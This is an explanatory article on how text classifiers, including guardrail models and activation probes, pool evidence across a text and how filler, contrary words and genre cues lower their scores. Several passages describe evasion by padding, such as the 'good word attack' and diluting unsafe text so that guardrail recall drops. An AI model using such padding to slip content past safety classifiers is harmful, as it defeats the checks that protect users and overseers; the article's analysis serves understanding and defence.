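# How text classifiers combine evidence across a passage, and how irrelevant text diverts them

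## What a text classifier is and how it reaches a decision

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "not spam". Websites use classifiers to find abusive comments, schools use them to look for machine-written essays, and companies that run chatbots apply them to users' questions and the chatbot's answers. Most of these classifiers give a yes-or-no answer. By convention, "positive" means that the text has the property the classifier is meant to detect, so a spam email is a positive.

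The label applies to the whole text, but the reason for it is often in a small part. For example, one sentence can make a three-page letter a threat. That sentence is the decisive passage, the part that justifies the label under the rule the labellers follow. The classifier still processes the rest of the letter, which can change the result.

### From text to score to label

Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the classifier works with. *Words and Tokens*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2025), describes the common method, byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters, finds the two neighbours that occur together most often in a large body of text, merges them into a new unit, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The resulting vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most English words get a token of their own, while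 a rarer word breaks into pieces, as "lower" might break into "low" and "er". Words in other languages tend to take more tokens. In one of the chapter's examples, a Spanish recipe sentence of 16 words takes 33 tokens, and its 14-word English translation takes 18. This matters for long texts because classifiers limit text length in tokens. At the rates of that one sentence, 512 tokens hold roughly 400 words of English but only 250 of Spanish.

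Next comes the score, a single number that sums up the evidence. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, set out the simplest version. The classifier measures some features of the text (how often a certain word occurs, say), multiplies each by a weight, and adds everything up along with a constant:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A feature counts as evidence for the label if its weight is positive and against it if its weight is negative. The score z is the logarithm of the odds that the text has the label, or log-odds, so a score of zero means even odds. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts z into a probability.

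Their worked example is a film review of 66 words and punctuation marks, with weights assumed for the example. Three favourable words add 2.5 each, and two unfavourable words subtract 5 each. The word "no" subtracts 1.2, and three pronouns add 0.5 each. The natural logarithm of the length, 4.19, is multiplied by 0.7 and adds about 2.93. A constant of 0.1 brings the total to 0.833, which corresponds to a 70% probability that the review is favourable.

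The length term contributes about 2.9 to the score. Without it, the score would be −2.1 and the probability about 11%, so the classifier labels this review favourable because of its length. Adding another 66 neutral words at the end would raise the probability to 79%, even though they express no opinion.

In the last step, the classifier gives the positive label to any text whose score is above a threshold. The textbook's threshold is a probability of 0.5, which is equivalent to a log-odds of zero, but whoever runs the classifier can choose a different one.

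### How training sets the weights

People usually collect correctly labelled texts and let an algorithm adjust the weights until the classifier's answers come close to those labels, rather than choosing the weights by hand. A formula called the loss measures how far off each answer is. For the review above, a probability of 70% gives a loss of 0.36 if the review is favourable and 1.2 if it is not. After each example or small batch of examples, the algorithm moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This is called gradient descent.

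Jurafsky and Martin carry out one such step on a favourable review with three favourable words and two unfavourable ones, starting with all weights at zero. The weight for favourable words rises to 0.15, and the weight for unfavourable words rises to 0.10, although it should fall. Each weight changes in proportion to how much of its feature the text contains, so every feature present in a positive example gains some weight, whether or not it had anything to do with the label. Later examples correct this, because unfavourable words appear mostly in unfavourable reviews. But if an irrelevant feature accompanies the same label throughout the training collection, nothing in the procedure removes the weight it has gained.

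### Counting the errors

A classifier can miss a positive text or wrongly flag a negative one, and a single percentage doesn't show which kind of error it makes. Suppose a filter processes 1,000 texts, 50 of them positive. It catches 40 of the positive texts and flags 19 of the 950 negative ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of positive texts caught | 40 / 50 | 80% |
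| Precision: share of flagged texts that are positive | 40 / 59 | about 68% |
| False alarm rate: share of negative texts flagged | 19 / 950 | 2% |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.80 × 0.68 / (0.80 + 0.68) | about 73% |

Accuracy, the share of all texts labelled correctly, is 97.1% here, but a filter that never flags anything would reach 95%. Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common positives are. If only 5 texts in 1,000 were positive, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of about 17%.

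All of these figures apply at a single threshold. As Google explains in its machine learning course, raising the threshold tends to reduce false alarms and increase misses, and lowering it does the reverse. When added text lowers scores, an operator can avoid some of the resulting misses by lowering the threshold, but this usually causes more false alarms.

### The kinds of classifier, and what each takes in

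**A linear word-count classifier** applies the weighted sum above to counts of words. Early statistical spam filters worked in much this way. *Effectiveness and Limitations of Statistical Spam Filters* (Banday and Jan, 2009) describes the naive Bayes version. For each label, "spam" and "legitimate", it multiplies together the probabilities of the message's words under that label, then picks the label with the larger product. Taking logarithms turns each product into a sum again. The filter correctly labelled about 97% of 8,000 emails from accounts that Banday and Jan had set up. Such a classifier accepts text of any length but discards word order. Lecture slides from the University of Massachusetts give the example "i hate the actor i love the movie", which has the same word counts as "i love the actor i hate the movie". The slides add that word counts work well for recognising genre and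 author, so even a classifier this simple can use them to pick up signs of what sort of text it is processing.

**A transformer encoder** is a neural network that represents each token as a list of numbers and revises those lists layer by layer. Each revision is a weighted mixture of information from tokens across the text, and the network learns in training how to set the weights. This weighting, called attention, lets the representation of "hate" depend on whether "actor" or "movie" follows. A small final layer then produces the score.

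Encoders have a hard limit on input length. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, noted that many working systems still relied on older encoders limited to 512 tokens, and built ModernBERT, which accepts 8,192. In ModernBERT, only every third layer lets a token draw on the entire text; in the other layers it draws on a neighbourhood of 128 tokens. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) offers versions at both lengths, with the 512-token ones intended for short texts and more efficient operation. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), which describes software for directing requests to suitable models, extends an encoder to 32,768 tokens and splits longer texts into overlapping pieces, called windows, which the classifier scores separately.

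Without windows, the standard preparation is to bring every text to one fixed length, as Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) describe in *Text-CRS*. Software cuts the end off texts that are too long and adds blank symbols, called padding tokens, to those that are too short. Warner and colleagues call these "semantically empty tokens" and remove them to save computing time; other systems normally mask them so that they carry no weight. Padding tokens are easy to confuse with filler text, which consists of real words that have no bearing on the label. Filler is not masked, so the classifier processes it exactly as it processes the decisive passage.

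**A prompted language model** is a general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots, that receives the text and an instruction such as "Is this email fraudulent?" It needs no labelled examples. It answers in words, but it also computes probabilities for possible continuations, and these can serve as a score. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, supplied two ready-made answers, one for each label, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them. Large current models can accept book-length inputs, so the text seldom has to be cut to fit.

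Lower cost and faster responses help explain why encoders remain in use. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared encoders trained for the task with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard test sets. The encoders matched or beat the prompted models while running faster and at lower cost. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test sets consist of film reviews, news items and encyclopedia entries, where most of the text is relevant to the label, so the comparison has little bearing on a long text with one decisive sentence.

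**A guardrail model** is a language model that developers have trained further to label another model's prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, drawing on a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Its input contains a written policy and the conversation, and the first token of its output is "safe" or "unsafe". As *TWGuard* (2026) points out, this gives only a verdict at a fixed threshold, so anyone who wants a score must take it from the probability of that first token. If "unsafe" has a probability of 30%, the model will normally answer "safe", but an operator who has set a threshold of 25% will still flag the text. Most guardrail models judge finished text, but the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a variant that labels each token of an answer as the other model produces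 it.

A guardrail model may have room for a long document without having learned to handle one, because its training set may contain nothing similar. Inan and colleagues trained their model on sequences of at most 4,096 tokens, and Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) observe in *LongGuard* that developers train and test guardrails almost exclusively on short text.

**A probe** is a small classifier, often linear, that works on the activations of a larger language model, the numbers the model computes internally for each token. Since the larger model computes them anyway, running a probe adds almost no computation. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on one layer of a 70-billion-parameter model to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. At a false alarm rate of 1%, their best probe had a recall of 43%, compared with 55% for the best language model they compared it with, but the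 probes used about a millionth of the computation. A probe has access to every token the larger model has processed, but it is hard to combine thousands of per-token results into one score for the text. The rule for combining them is called pooling, and averaging over all tokens can give a very different score from taking the single highest value.

### Three ways irrelevant text changes the decision

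Take an email that opens with a fraud of 20 words: the recipient's mailbox will close tonight unless they enter their password on a linked page. Below it the sender has pasted 480 words from a gardening club's newsletter, all of them harmless. The labelling rule calls an email fraudulent if any part of it tries to trick the reader out of a password. The correct label is therefore "fraudulent", with or without the newsletter. (With the newsletter on top, an encoder limited to 512 tokens would probably cut off the fraud before computing anything. That is a loss of text, and splitting into windows addresses it. The trouble described below arises even when the whole email fits.)

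The newsletter can dilute the evidence. Suppose a classifier gives each word of the fraud a score of 0.2 and each word of the newsletter zero, then averages over the email and flags anything above 0.1. The fraud alone averages 0.2, so the filter catches it. With the newsletter attached, the average is 4/500, or 0.008, and the email goes through. The newsletter lowers the average only by adding words to divide by. A classifier that added the scores instead would get 4 in both cases. Real networks are more complicated, but the effect is large in them too. Chen and colleagues surrounded unsafe passages with neutral Wikipedia text and found that recall across 15 guardrail configurations fell by an average of 50 percentage points as the total grew from about 250 words to about 32,000. They attribute most of the loss to dilution.

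Even when a classifier adds word scores, the newsletter can lower the total if its words count as evidence against fraud. Suppose words like "tulip" and "committee" occurred mostly in honest mail during training, and each newsletter word scores −0.01. Together, 480 of them contribute −4.8, which lowers the total from 4 to −0.8. If the total is a log-odds, the probability of fraud falls from 98% to 31%. The effect depends on which words the sender pastes as well as how many. Banday and Jan listed the deliberate use of such words, the "good word attack", among the tricks that spammers used on statistical filters. Irrelevant words can also raise the score. For example, an honest newsletter could include a warning never to enter a password on a linked page. That warning would be a distractor, irrelevant text that resembles the evidence the classifier responds to, and might cause the classifier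 to flag the newsletter as fraud.

The newsletter's form can also affect the score. A masthead, an issue number and an unsubscribe line are genre cues, which mark the email as a newsletter whatever its articles are about. If nearly every newsletter in the training collection was legitimate, the classifier may have learned to lower the score for the form alone, and a few lines of layout could then lower it as much as hundreds of words about tulips. This effect would remain if the articles were about football instead of gardening, but would disappear if the layout were removed. If the labellers had instead treated bulk mail as spam, the same masthead would raise the score, and the filter would flag both the fraud and the club's honest newsletters because of their form.

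One pasted newsletter can do all of this at once, and a lower score does not show which effect caused it. In a word-count classifier, contrary evidence and genre cues overlap anyway, since "unsubscribe" is both a word with a weight and a sign of a newsletter. The cause still matters to whoever has to repair the filter. Dilution comes from how the classifier combines evidence, so a different pooling rule may help. A misleading weight on tulips or mastheads comes from the training examples, and changing the pooling rule will not remove it.

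## Deciding which parts of a text the label should depend on

The gardening newsletter was irrelevant only because the label depended on whether any part of the email tried to trick someone out of a password. If the label depended instead on what the email mainly consists of, the 480 words of gardening would outweigh the 20 words of fraud, and a classifier would be correct to lower its score when the newsletter was added. We therefore have to choose the labelling rule before we can call any text filler or any change in score an error.

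### Three kinds of rule

Under some rules, a single passage is enough to decide the label, and US law on threatening letters comes close to this. Under the Ninth Circuit's *8.14 Mailing Threatening Communications*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts, the jury must find that the defendant mailed a letter "containing a threat" to kidnap or injure someone. A letter with three pages of family news around the threat still contains it. But the jury must also find that the sender meant to communicate a threat, and the other pages can affect that finding, for example if they show that the line comes from a play the two correspondents are rehearsing.

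Under other rules, the label depends partly on how much of the text is relevant. US law on commercial email applies to messages whose "primary purpose" is commercial, and the eCFR's *§ 316.3 Primary purpose* explains how to decide this when a message mixes advertising with other content, such as articles. The message counts as commercial if its subject line promises advertising. Otherwise, the decision depends on how a reasonable recipient would interpret the body. Relevant factors include the proportion of the message that is advertising, whether the advertising comes first, and how colour and type size draw attention to it. Adding articles can therefore properly change the label, because it lowers the proportion of advertising.

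A third kind of rule requires reading the text as a whole. A satirical essay may contain no sentence that is satirical by itself. A scheme can be spread over several messages that separately ask for a person's birthday, the name of a first pet and a mother's maiden name. Each message is small talk, but together they collect the answers to a bank's security questions. A newspaper's political slant often lies in which stories it runs. In *MIL-BERT*, Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh (2026) trained a classifier on bags of excerpts from news sources. Its F1, averaged over the three political labels, was 0.87 for whole sources but 0.39 for single articles. Some of that gap comes from the training, since a system trained on labelled articles made much smaller errors on articles.

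Changing the rule for a label can change which parts of a text count as evidence. An English test of 1868 allowed a court to judge a book obscene by the effect of an isolated excerpt. The US Supreme Court later rejected that test in favour of one based on the dominant theme of the material taken as a whole, which made the rest of the book relevant.

### The multiple-instance assumption

Machine learning has a formal version of the one-passage rule. In multiple-instance learning, the training labels belong to collections, called bags, and the items inside, called instances, have no labels that the algorithm can use. For text, the bag is usually a document and the instances are its sentences or windows. Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple Instance Learning*, give the standard assumption, where Y is the bag's label and yᵢ the unseen label of instance i:

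Y = +1 if at least one yᵢ = +1

Y = −1 if every yᵢ = −1

A negative label means that every sentence in the document is negative, while a positive label means only that at least one sentence is positive, without identifying which. A negative sentence therefore cannot make the document positive or offset a positive sentence elsewhere.

A classifier trained on data labelled by this rule does not necessarily follow it. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, built artificial training sets that contained two signals, an easy one that violated the assumption and a slightly harder one that respected it. They then altered the easy signal in the test sets in a way that should not have affected any label. A model failed if it ranked positive bags above negative ones better than chance on the training data but worse than chance on the test data. Five prominent neural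 models failed. They could learn, for instance, to label a bag positive unless it contained a particular harmless item, which is the weakness that "good word" spam exploits. An older network that scores each instance separately and takes the highest score passed the test of the standard assumption.

The assumption is wrong for many tasks, as Carbonneau and colleagues show with examples from pictures. A beach needs both sand and water, because sand alone could be a desert and water alone the open sea. A traffic jam needs many cars, even though each car is a positive instance. The bank-question scheme resembles the beach, and a rule against repeated insults resembles the traffic jam. A classifier can handle such cases by counting how often each kind of evidence occurs and requiring certain counts. The harmless rest of the text still doesn't affect the label, because the classifier doesn't count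 it.

A rule based on the share of positive instances also needs the size of the bag. *Multiple Instance Learning for ECG Risk Stratification* (2018), which deals with heart recordings, adopts the "collective assumption" that positive and negative bags differ in their percentage of positive instances. Harmless instances then affect the label because adding them lowers that percentage. The framework gives little help with satire, since a single sentence may have no sensible label yᵢ and a bag discards the order of the sentences.

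### When context should change the label

Quotation is a problem even under a one-passage rule, because the same words can be a violation in one text and not in another. Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. Someone who writes that a vaccine is an experimental gene therapy uses the claim, while someone who replies that this claim is inaccurate only mentions it. Such replies are counter-speech, writing that opposes harmful speech and often repeats it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) examined 1,826 pairs of harmful statements and replies and found that the longest run of words shared by both averaged 3.4 words. A classifier could not tell the statement from the reply if its window held only those shared words.

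In one set of tests, the toxicity score of Perspective, a widely used moderation service, wrongly flagged 20% of the counter-speech against hate. GPT-4 labelled 9% of it hateful, and labelled 10% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. GPT-4's error rate was 16% on counter-speech for which it had also mistaken mention for use in a separate question, and 5% on the rest. Newer models have replaced these, so the rates are out of date, but any rule for labelling news reports, court documents or victims' accounts still has to specify how to treat quoted words.

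Context can also lie outside the text. "Keep the hell out" looks hostile until one learns that the previous comment asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) give this example in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, where they measured how often context changes a comment's rating. They took 10,000 news-site comments, each already rated by ten people without context, and had five other people rate each one with the preceding comment in view. A comment's score was the share of raters who found it toxic. The score stayed the same for 66.1% of comments, fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. Some of those changes must be chance, because different people did the two ratings and five raters cannot produce a score of one in ten. When Xenos and colleagues reduced the scores to a yes-or-no label, 94.7% of the labels stayed the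 same.

So context changed about one label in twenty. *Toxicity Detection* (2020) found a similar rate in a smaller experiment, 13 of 250 randomly chosen Wikipedia comments, but there context raised toxicity more often than it lowered it.

Other collections give higher figures. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) reanalysed about 8,000 tweets that one pool of raters had judged twice, three months apart, first without context and then with up to five earlier tweets. The label changed for 12%, and four-fifths of the changes were from toxic to non-toxic. One of the three researchers reviewed all 1,070 changed cases and concluded that context had been necessary in 55% of them, or roughly 7% of all the tweets. In the rest, the researcher found that the raters had made a mistake in one of the rounds or that the tweet was unclear either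 way.

Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, found that context changed far more labels. Separate groups of raters labelled 6,846 Reddit comments as hate, counter-hate or neutral, with and without the preceding comment. According to the abstract, the label changed for most comments, but the published percentages work out at about 38%. Of the comments labelled counter-hate in context, only 26% were labelled counter-hate without it, while 55% were labelled neutral and 19% hate. The design raised the overall figure because each pair of comments had to contain a word from a list of hate terms, and counter-hate is hard to recognise without the comment it counters. Someone building a filter therefore can't rely on a rate from another collection, and needs to have a sample of their own texts rated with and without context.

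The direction of the change also varies. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) added machine-written conversation around posts about eight social groups. This context tended to change labels from benign to toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and from toxic to benign for posts about the other five groups.

Giving a classifier the surrounding conversation does not always improve it. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that joining the earlier tweets to each tweet in the twice-rated collection made classification worse. Xenos and colleagues found that giving Perspective the preceding comment clearly reduced its error only on comments whose human ratings had shifted with context. The conversation decides the label for a few comments but is irrelevant to most. *Joint Detection of Constructive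 Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) notes that most systems still judge each comment in isolation, which avoids the irrelevant text but mislabels the few comments that depend on context.

### Giving a language model the rule

With a prompted language model, the builder can simply write the rule into the prompt. In September 2026, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether models then apply it. They wrote three criteria:

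- Appearance: sensitive language counts only if it is "explicit, repeated, severe, or dominant in the content". Brief, mild or incidental mentions are safe.
- Intention: the author must personally express, endorse or encourage harmful behaviour.
- Demonstration: the text must itself give practical guidance or detail that someone could imitate. Asking for guidance does not count.

The appearance criterion joins two kinds of rule with an "or". A single severe passage is enough, but milder language must be repeated or take up much of the text.

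Four models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged texts from four public moderation collections, with a separate request for each criterion. The collections have only one mixed label per text, so the researchers needed new labels for each criterion. To produce them, GPT-4.1 rated every text from 0 to 10 on six properties, such as how much sensitive language it contained and how much the writer kept their distance from the topic, and fixed formulas converted the ratings into labels. Five people also labelled 200 of the texts to check the results. Their majority vote agreed with the formulas on 82% of texts for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration.

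The results for 20,000 comments from news sites show the pattern:

| Label the model had to match | Gemini 2.5 Pro: accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Pro: recall | GPT-5.2: accuracy | GPT-5.2: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixed label | 77% | 92% | 76% | 92% |
| Appearance | 57% | 91% | 63% | 94% |
| Intention | 92% | 25% | 91% | 33% |
| Demonstration | 99% | 50% | 98% | 75% |

Under the appearance criterion, the models caught nearly everything but also flagged many harmless comments. At least one model flagged a comment that complained about a bad film and contained one mild swear word. The models missed most of the comments that met the intention criterion, but their accuracy was high because there were few such comments.

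Zhang and colleagues also looked at texts for which two criteria required different answers. When the labels for intention and demonstration should have differed, GPT-5.2 got both right for 17% to 53% of texts, depending on the collection, and Gemini for 7% to 47%. Llama flagged a question about how to kill someone and get away with it under both criteria, although the question contains no instructions and only expresses an intention. This weakness remained with both stricter and looser formulas.

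The study provides less evidence about dominance. Its reference label for appearance depends on one rating of sensitive language, and any score above 2 out of 10 counts as unsafe, so the study cannot show whether a model weighs repetition or share correctly. Newer models have also overtaken the ones it tested. The design remains useful because ordinary test sets hide this kind of failure. Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) point out in *BingoGuard* that annotation guidelines differ between moderation datasets, so an answer that is safe in one may be unsafe in another. Texts that get different labels under two plausible rules show which rule a model is following.

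### A procedure, worked on one thread

The first step is to write the rule as a question, with the conditions for each answer and some borderline examples, because a classifier cannot be expected to decide cases that the rule leaves open. The instructions that Zhang and colleagues gave their five annotators are a good example, and include an "uncertain" option for ambiguous texts. Even so, pairs of annotators agreed on average only 70% of the time about appearance and 71% about intention, in a sample chosen to be difficult.

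Next, people mark the passages that decide the label in a sample of texts. They can check their marking by deleting the marked passages. If the label would stay the same, they have missed something or the labeling rule does not depend on particular passages. Finally, they list edits that must not change the label and edits that must change it. They need both lists because a classifier that gives every text the same label passes every test from the first list.

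An invented thread on a woodworking forum has eight posts and 400 words. Someone asks which second-hand table saw to buy (50 words), and two long replies compare saws and blades (180 words). One user threatens to break another user's hands if he posts again (20 words), and the next user quotes the threat and asks a moderator to remove it (30 words). Three more users, who claim not to know one another, praise the same shop and each offer "my personal referral code" (120 words in total), but the code is identical in all three posts.

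| | One passage suffices | The share matters | The whole together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does any post threaten someone with harm? | Is more than half the thread promotion? | Are supposed strangers advertising together? |
| Label | Yes | No: 120 of 400 words, or 30% | Yes |
| What decides it | The 20-word threat | The amount of promotion and the length of the thread | The three shop posts, their authors and the shared code |
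| Must leave the label alone | Deleting the two long replies about saws | Replacing those replies with equally long ones about football | Deleting the two long replies about saws |
| Must alter the label | Deleting the threat but keeping the post that quotes it | Deleting those replies, which raises promotion to 120 of 220 words, or 55% | Giving each of the three users a different code |

Deleting the advice about saws should leave the label unchanged under two of the rules and must reverse it under the other. The edits also expose different faults. A classifier that still reports a threat after the first column's deletion is reacting to the quotation. One that scores each post separately and keeps the highest score will miss the advertising ring, because a single referral code is ordinary on a forum. If the moderators want answers to all three questions, they need three labels, because with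 a single label for "breaks the rules", nobody could say whether deleting the advice about saws should change it.

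## Choosing how evidence from different words is combined

A classifier that scores words, sentences or posts one at a time needs a pooling rule to combine those scores into one score for the whole text. The best pooling rule depends on the labelling rule. In the woodworking thread, taking the highest post score works well for finding the threat, while averaging the scores works well for estimating how much of the thread is promotion. The pooling rule also determines how a text's length affects its score.

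### Why word-count filters add their scores

The naive Bayes spam filter adds up word scores, and its derivation shows when that is correct. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an email is spam, given its words, are the odds before reading it multiplied by a ratio: the probability of those words in spam divided by their probability in legitimate mail. The "naive" assumption is that, within each kind of mail, every word occurs independently of the others. The probability of all the words is then the product of their separate probabilities, and the ratio splits into one factor per word:

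odds(spam, given the words) = odds(spam) × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Here rᵢ is the probability of word i in spam divided by its probability in legitimate mail. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds = ln odds(spam) + ln r₁ + ln r₂ + … + ln rₙ

So the score of a word is ln r. A word equally common in both kinds of mail scores zero, so adding any number of such words doesn't change the result. A word half as common in spam as in legitimate mail scores −0.69, and ten of them divide the odds of spam by 1,024.

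Words in real messages are not independent, so naive Bayes can count the same evidence more than once. Suppose that a mailing program adds the same ten-word footer to 40% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, and that these words occur nowhere else. The footer is one piece of evidence and should multiply the odds of spam by 4. Naive Bayes instead multiplies the odds by 4 for each of the ten words, or by about a million in total. If the odds were even beforehand, the correct probability of spam is 80%, but the filter computes 99.9999%. The same error can hide a fraud. A ten-word footer that is four times as common in legitimate mail as in spam would lower the log-odds by 13.9, far more than enough to cancel the mailbox fraud's log-odds total of 4 in the newsletter example.

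Logistic regression also adds scores, but it is less prone to overcounting words that appear together because training adjusts all the weights jointly. If ten words in a footer always appear together, they can share a total weight of ln 4, or about 0.14 each. This total is right for the footers in the training collection, but a sender who pasted the footer three times would still triple it.

### Four pooling rules on one example

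Let sᵢ be the score of token i in a text of n tokens. The common rules are:

- Sum: s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ
- Mean: (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n
- Maximum: the largest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ
- Attention: a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ, with weights aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

In the last rule, the network computes a second number for each token, the attention logit zᵢ. It determines how much the token counts, while sᵢ determines which way it counts. The weights are the softmax of the logits, so they are all positive and add up to 1. If all the logits are equal, attention is the same as the mean. If one logit is far above the rest, attention returns approximately that token's score.

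The table shows what happens as someone adds filler to a text with ten decisive tokens that score +6 each. The classifier flags anything above 1. For attention, the logits of the decisive tokens are 5 higher than those of the filler.

| Rule | No filler | Filler scores 0 | Filler scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60 | Stays at 60 | Falls to 1 at 59 filler tokens and to 0 at 60 |
| Mean | 6 | Falls to 1 at 50 filler tokens | Falls to 1 at 25 filler tokens |
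| Maximum | 6 | Stays at 6 | Stays at 6 |
| Attention | 6 | Falls to 1 at about 7,420 filler tokens | Falls to 1 at about 3,710 filler tokens |

Contrary evidence lowers both the sum and the mean, but dilution lowers only the mean. Both also lower the score under attention, but it takes many more tokens. If the logit gap between decisive and filler tokens is D, and there are m filler tokens that score zero, the decisive tokens have a combined weight of 10e^D / (10e^D + m). The text's score is six times that weight, so it falls to 1 when m = 50e^D. With a gap of zero, that takes 50 filler tokens, the same as for the mean. A gap of 5 multiplies this number by e⁵, or about 148.

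A single stray token can decide the maximum, even though the maximum looks ideal in this table. In a legitimate newsletter of 1,000 tokens, 999 might score −1 and one, perhaps the word "password" in an article about online safety, might score +6. The sum is then −993 and the mean is about −0.99. Attention still gives −0.09 if the stray token's logit is 5 above the rest. But the maximum is 6, so a filter that uses it flags the newsletter.

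Using the maximum token score is more likely to cause a false alarm as texts get longer. If each harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, the maximum wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts with 100 tokens, 10% of those with 1,000 and 63% of those with 10,000. Using the mean instead tends to miss positives in long texts.

A compromise is to average the ten highest scores. The original text then keeps its score of 6 however much filler is added, and the newsletter scores −0.3. But a decisive passage of one or two tokens may no longer be enough. Averaging the top tenth of the tokens would bring dilution back, because in a long text the top tenth includes filler. If the filler scores zero, the example would fall to the threshold when the text reaches 600 tokens. Some probes instead average the scores in a rolling window of neighbouring tokens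 and keep the highest average.

### How averaging loses a decisive passage

Irrelevant words usually get small, more or less random scores rather than exactly zero, and this variation further harms classification. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) studies a simplified model of this problem. Every text has L tokens, and each token is a list of random numbers. In positive texts, R tokens at unpredictable positions also contain a fixed pattern of strength θ. If the classifier scores tokens by how well they match the pattern, a token without it scores around zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and a token with it scores around θ.

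In the average, the pattern contributes θR/L. The random scores partly cancel and leave noise with a standard deviation of 1/√L. The result depends on the ratio of the two:

signal-to-noise ratio = θR / √L

Making the text four times as long therefore halves the ratio. If positive and negative texts are equally common, mean pooling's lowest possible error rate is Φ(−θR / 2√L), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. For ten decisive tokens of strength 3, that rate is 7% at 100 tokens, 32% at 1,000 and 44% at 10,000, compared with 50% for guessing. To keep the error rate constant, the signal has to grow in proportion to the square root of the length.

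An operator can't fix this by lowering the threshold for long texts, because these error rates already assume the best threshold for each length. Switching to the sum doesn't help either, since it multiplies both signal and noise by L. The sum was unaffected by neutral filler in the table only because that filler had no variation.

Averaging causes a related problem when a network represents each sentence as a vector, a list of numbers whose direction reflects its meaning. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, derived how far the average of k sentence vectors ends up from the sentences themselves. They measured distance as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so sentences with the same direction have distance 0 and unrelated ones have distance 1. If all the vectors have length 1 and the average distance between two sentences is C_pair, then the average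 distance from a sentence to the pooled vector is

C_mean = 1 − √(1 − C_pair × (k − 1)/k)

The more varied the sentences are, the less the pooled vector resembles them. But C_mean can be small even when the pooled vector barely reflects the one sentence that matters. For example, if nine newsletter sentences have identical vectors and one fraudulent sentence has an unrelated vector, C_pair is 0.2 and C_mean is only 0.09. The pooled vector has a cosine of 0.99 with each newsletter sentence but only 0.11 with the fraudulent one.

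Transformers do more than take an average, so Gao and colleagues also tested the formula on a real encoder. They joined ten sentences from scientific papers into one text, encoded the whole text, and compared its vector with those of the separate sentences. The more varied the sentences were, the further their vectors tended to be from the vector of the whole text (rank correlation 0.88 over 600 texts). Filler on a different subject is therefore likely to pull the text's representation further from the decisive passage than filler on the same subject.

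### How attention spreads out as the text grows

Attention can favour the decisive tokens, but the weights must always add up to 1, so every added token takes some weight from the others. Suppose one token's logit exceeds those of the other n − 1 tokens by D. Subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the softmax weights, so we can set the others to 0 and this one to D. Its weight is then

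a = e^D / (e^D + n − 1)

For the token to hold half the weight, e^D must equal n − 1, so D must be ln(n − 1).

| Tokens in the text | Weight of the token when D = 5 | D needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.2 |

Each tenfold increase in length requires the gap to grow by about 2.3. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved that an ordinary transformer can't keep widening the gap indefinitely. Their lemma assumes that all logits stay within a range of fixed width δ however long the text becomes. Then no token's weight can exceed e^δ/n. This is because the numerator of the softmax is at most the exponential of the highest possible logit, and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least the exponential of the lowest.

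They then showed that a transformer satisfies this assumption if its inputs come from a finite set, such as a vocabulary. A finite set of input vectors fits inside a bounded region. Each layer is a continuous function, so it maps that region to another bounded region, and a weighted average of vectors stays within the region that contains them. The logits at every layer therefore have fixed limits, and every attention head (one of the parallel attention calculations in a layer) must spread its weight thinly over a long enough text.

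How soon this happens depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues measured it in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on a program file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.7 across heads and ranged from 2.3 to 14.8. When δ is 5.7, no token in a text of that length can hold more than about 7% of the weight, but when δ is 14.8, one token could hold 99.8%. Both figures are upper limits because they assume that every other token has the lowest logit in the range. The theorem therefore guarantees that attention eventually spreads out as the text gets longer, but the sharpest heads might still focus well on emails of any realistic length.

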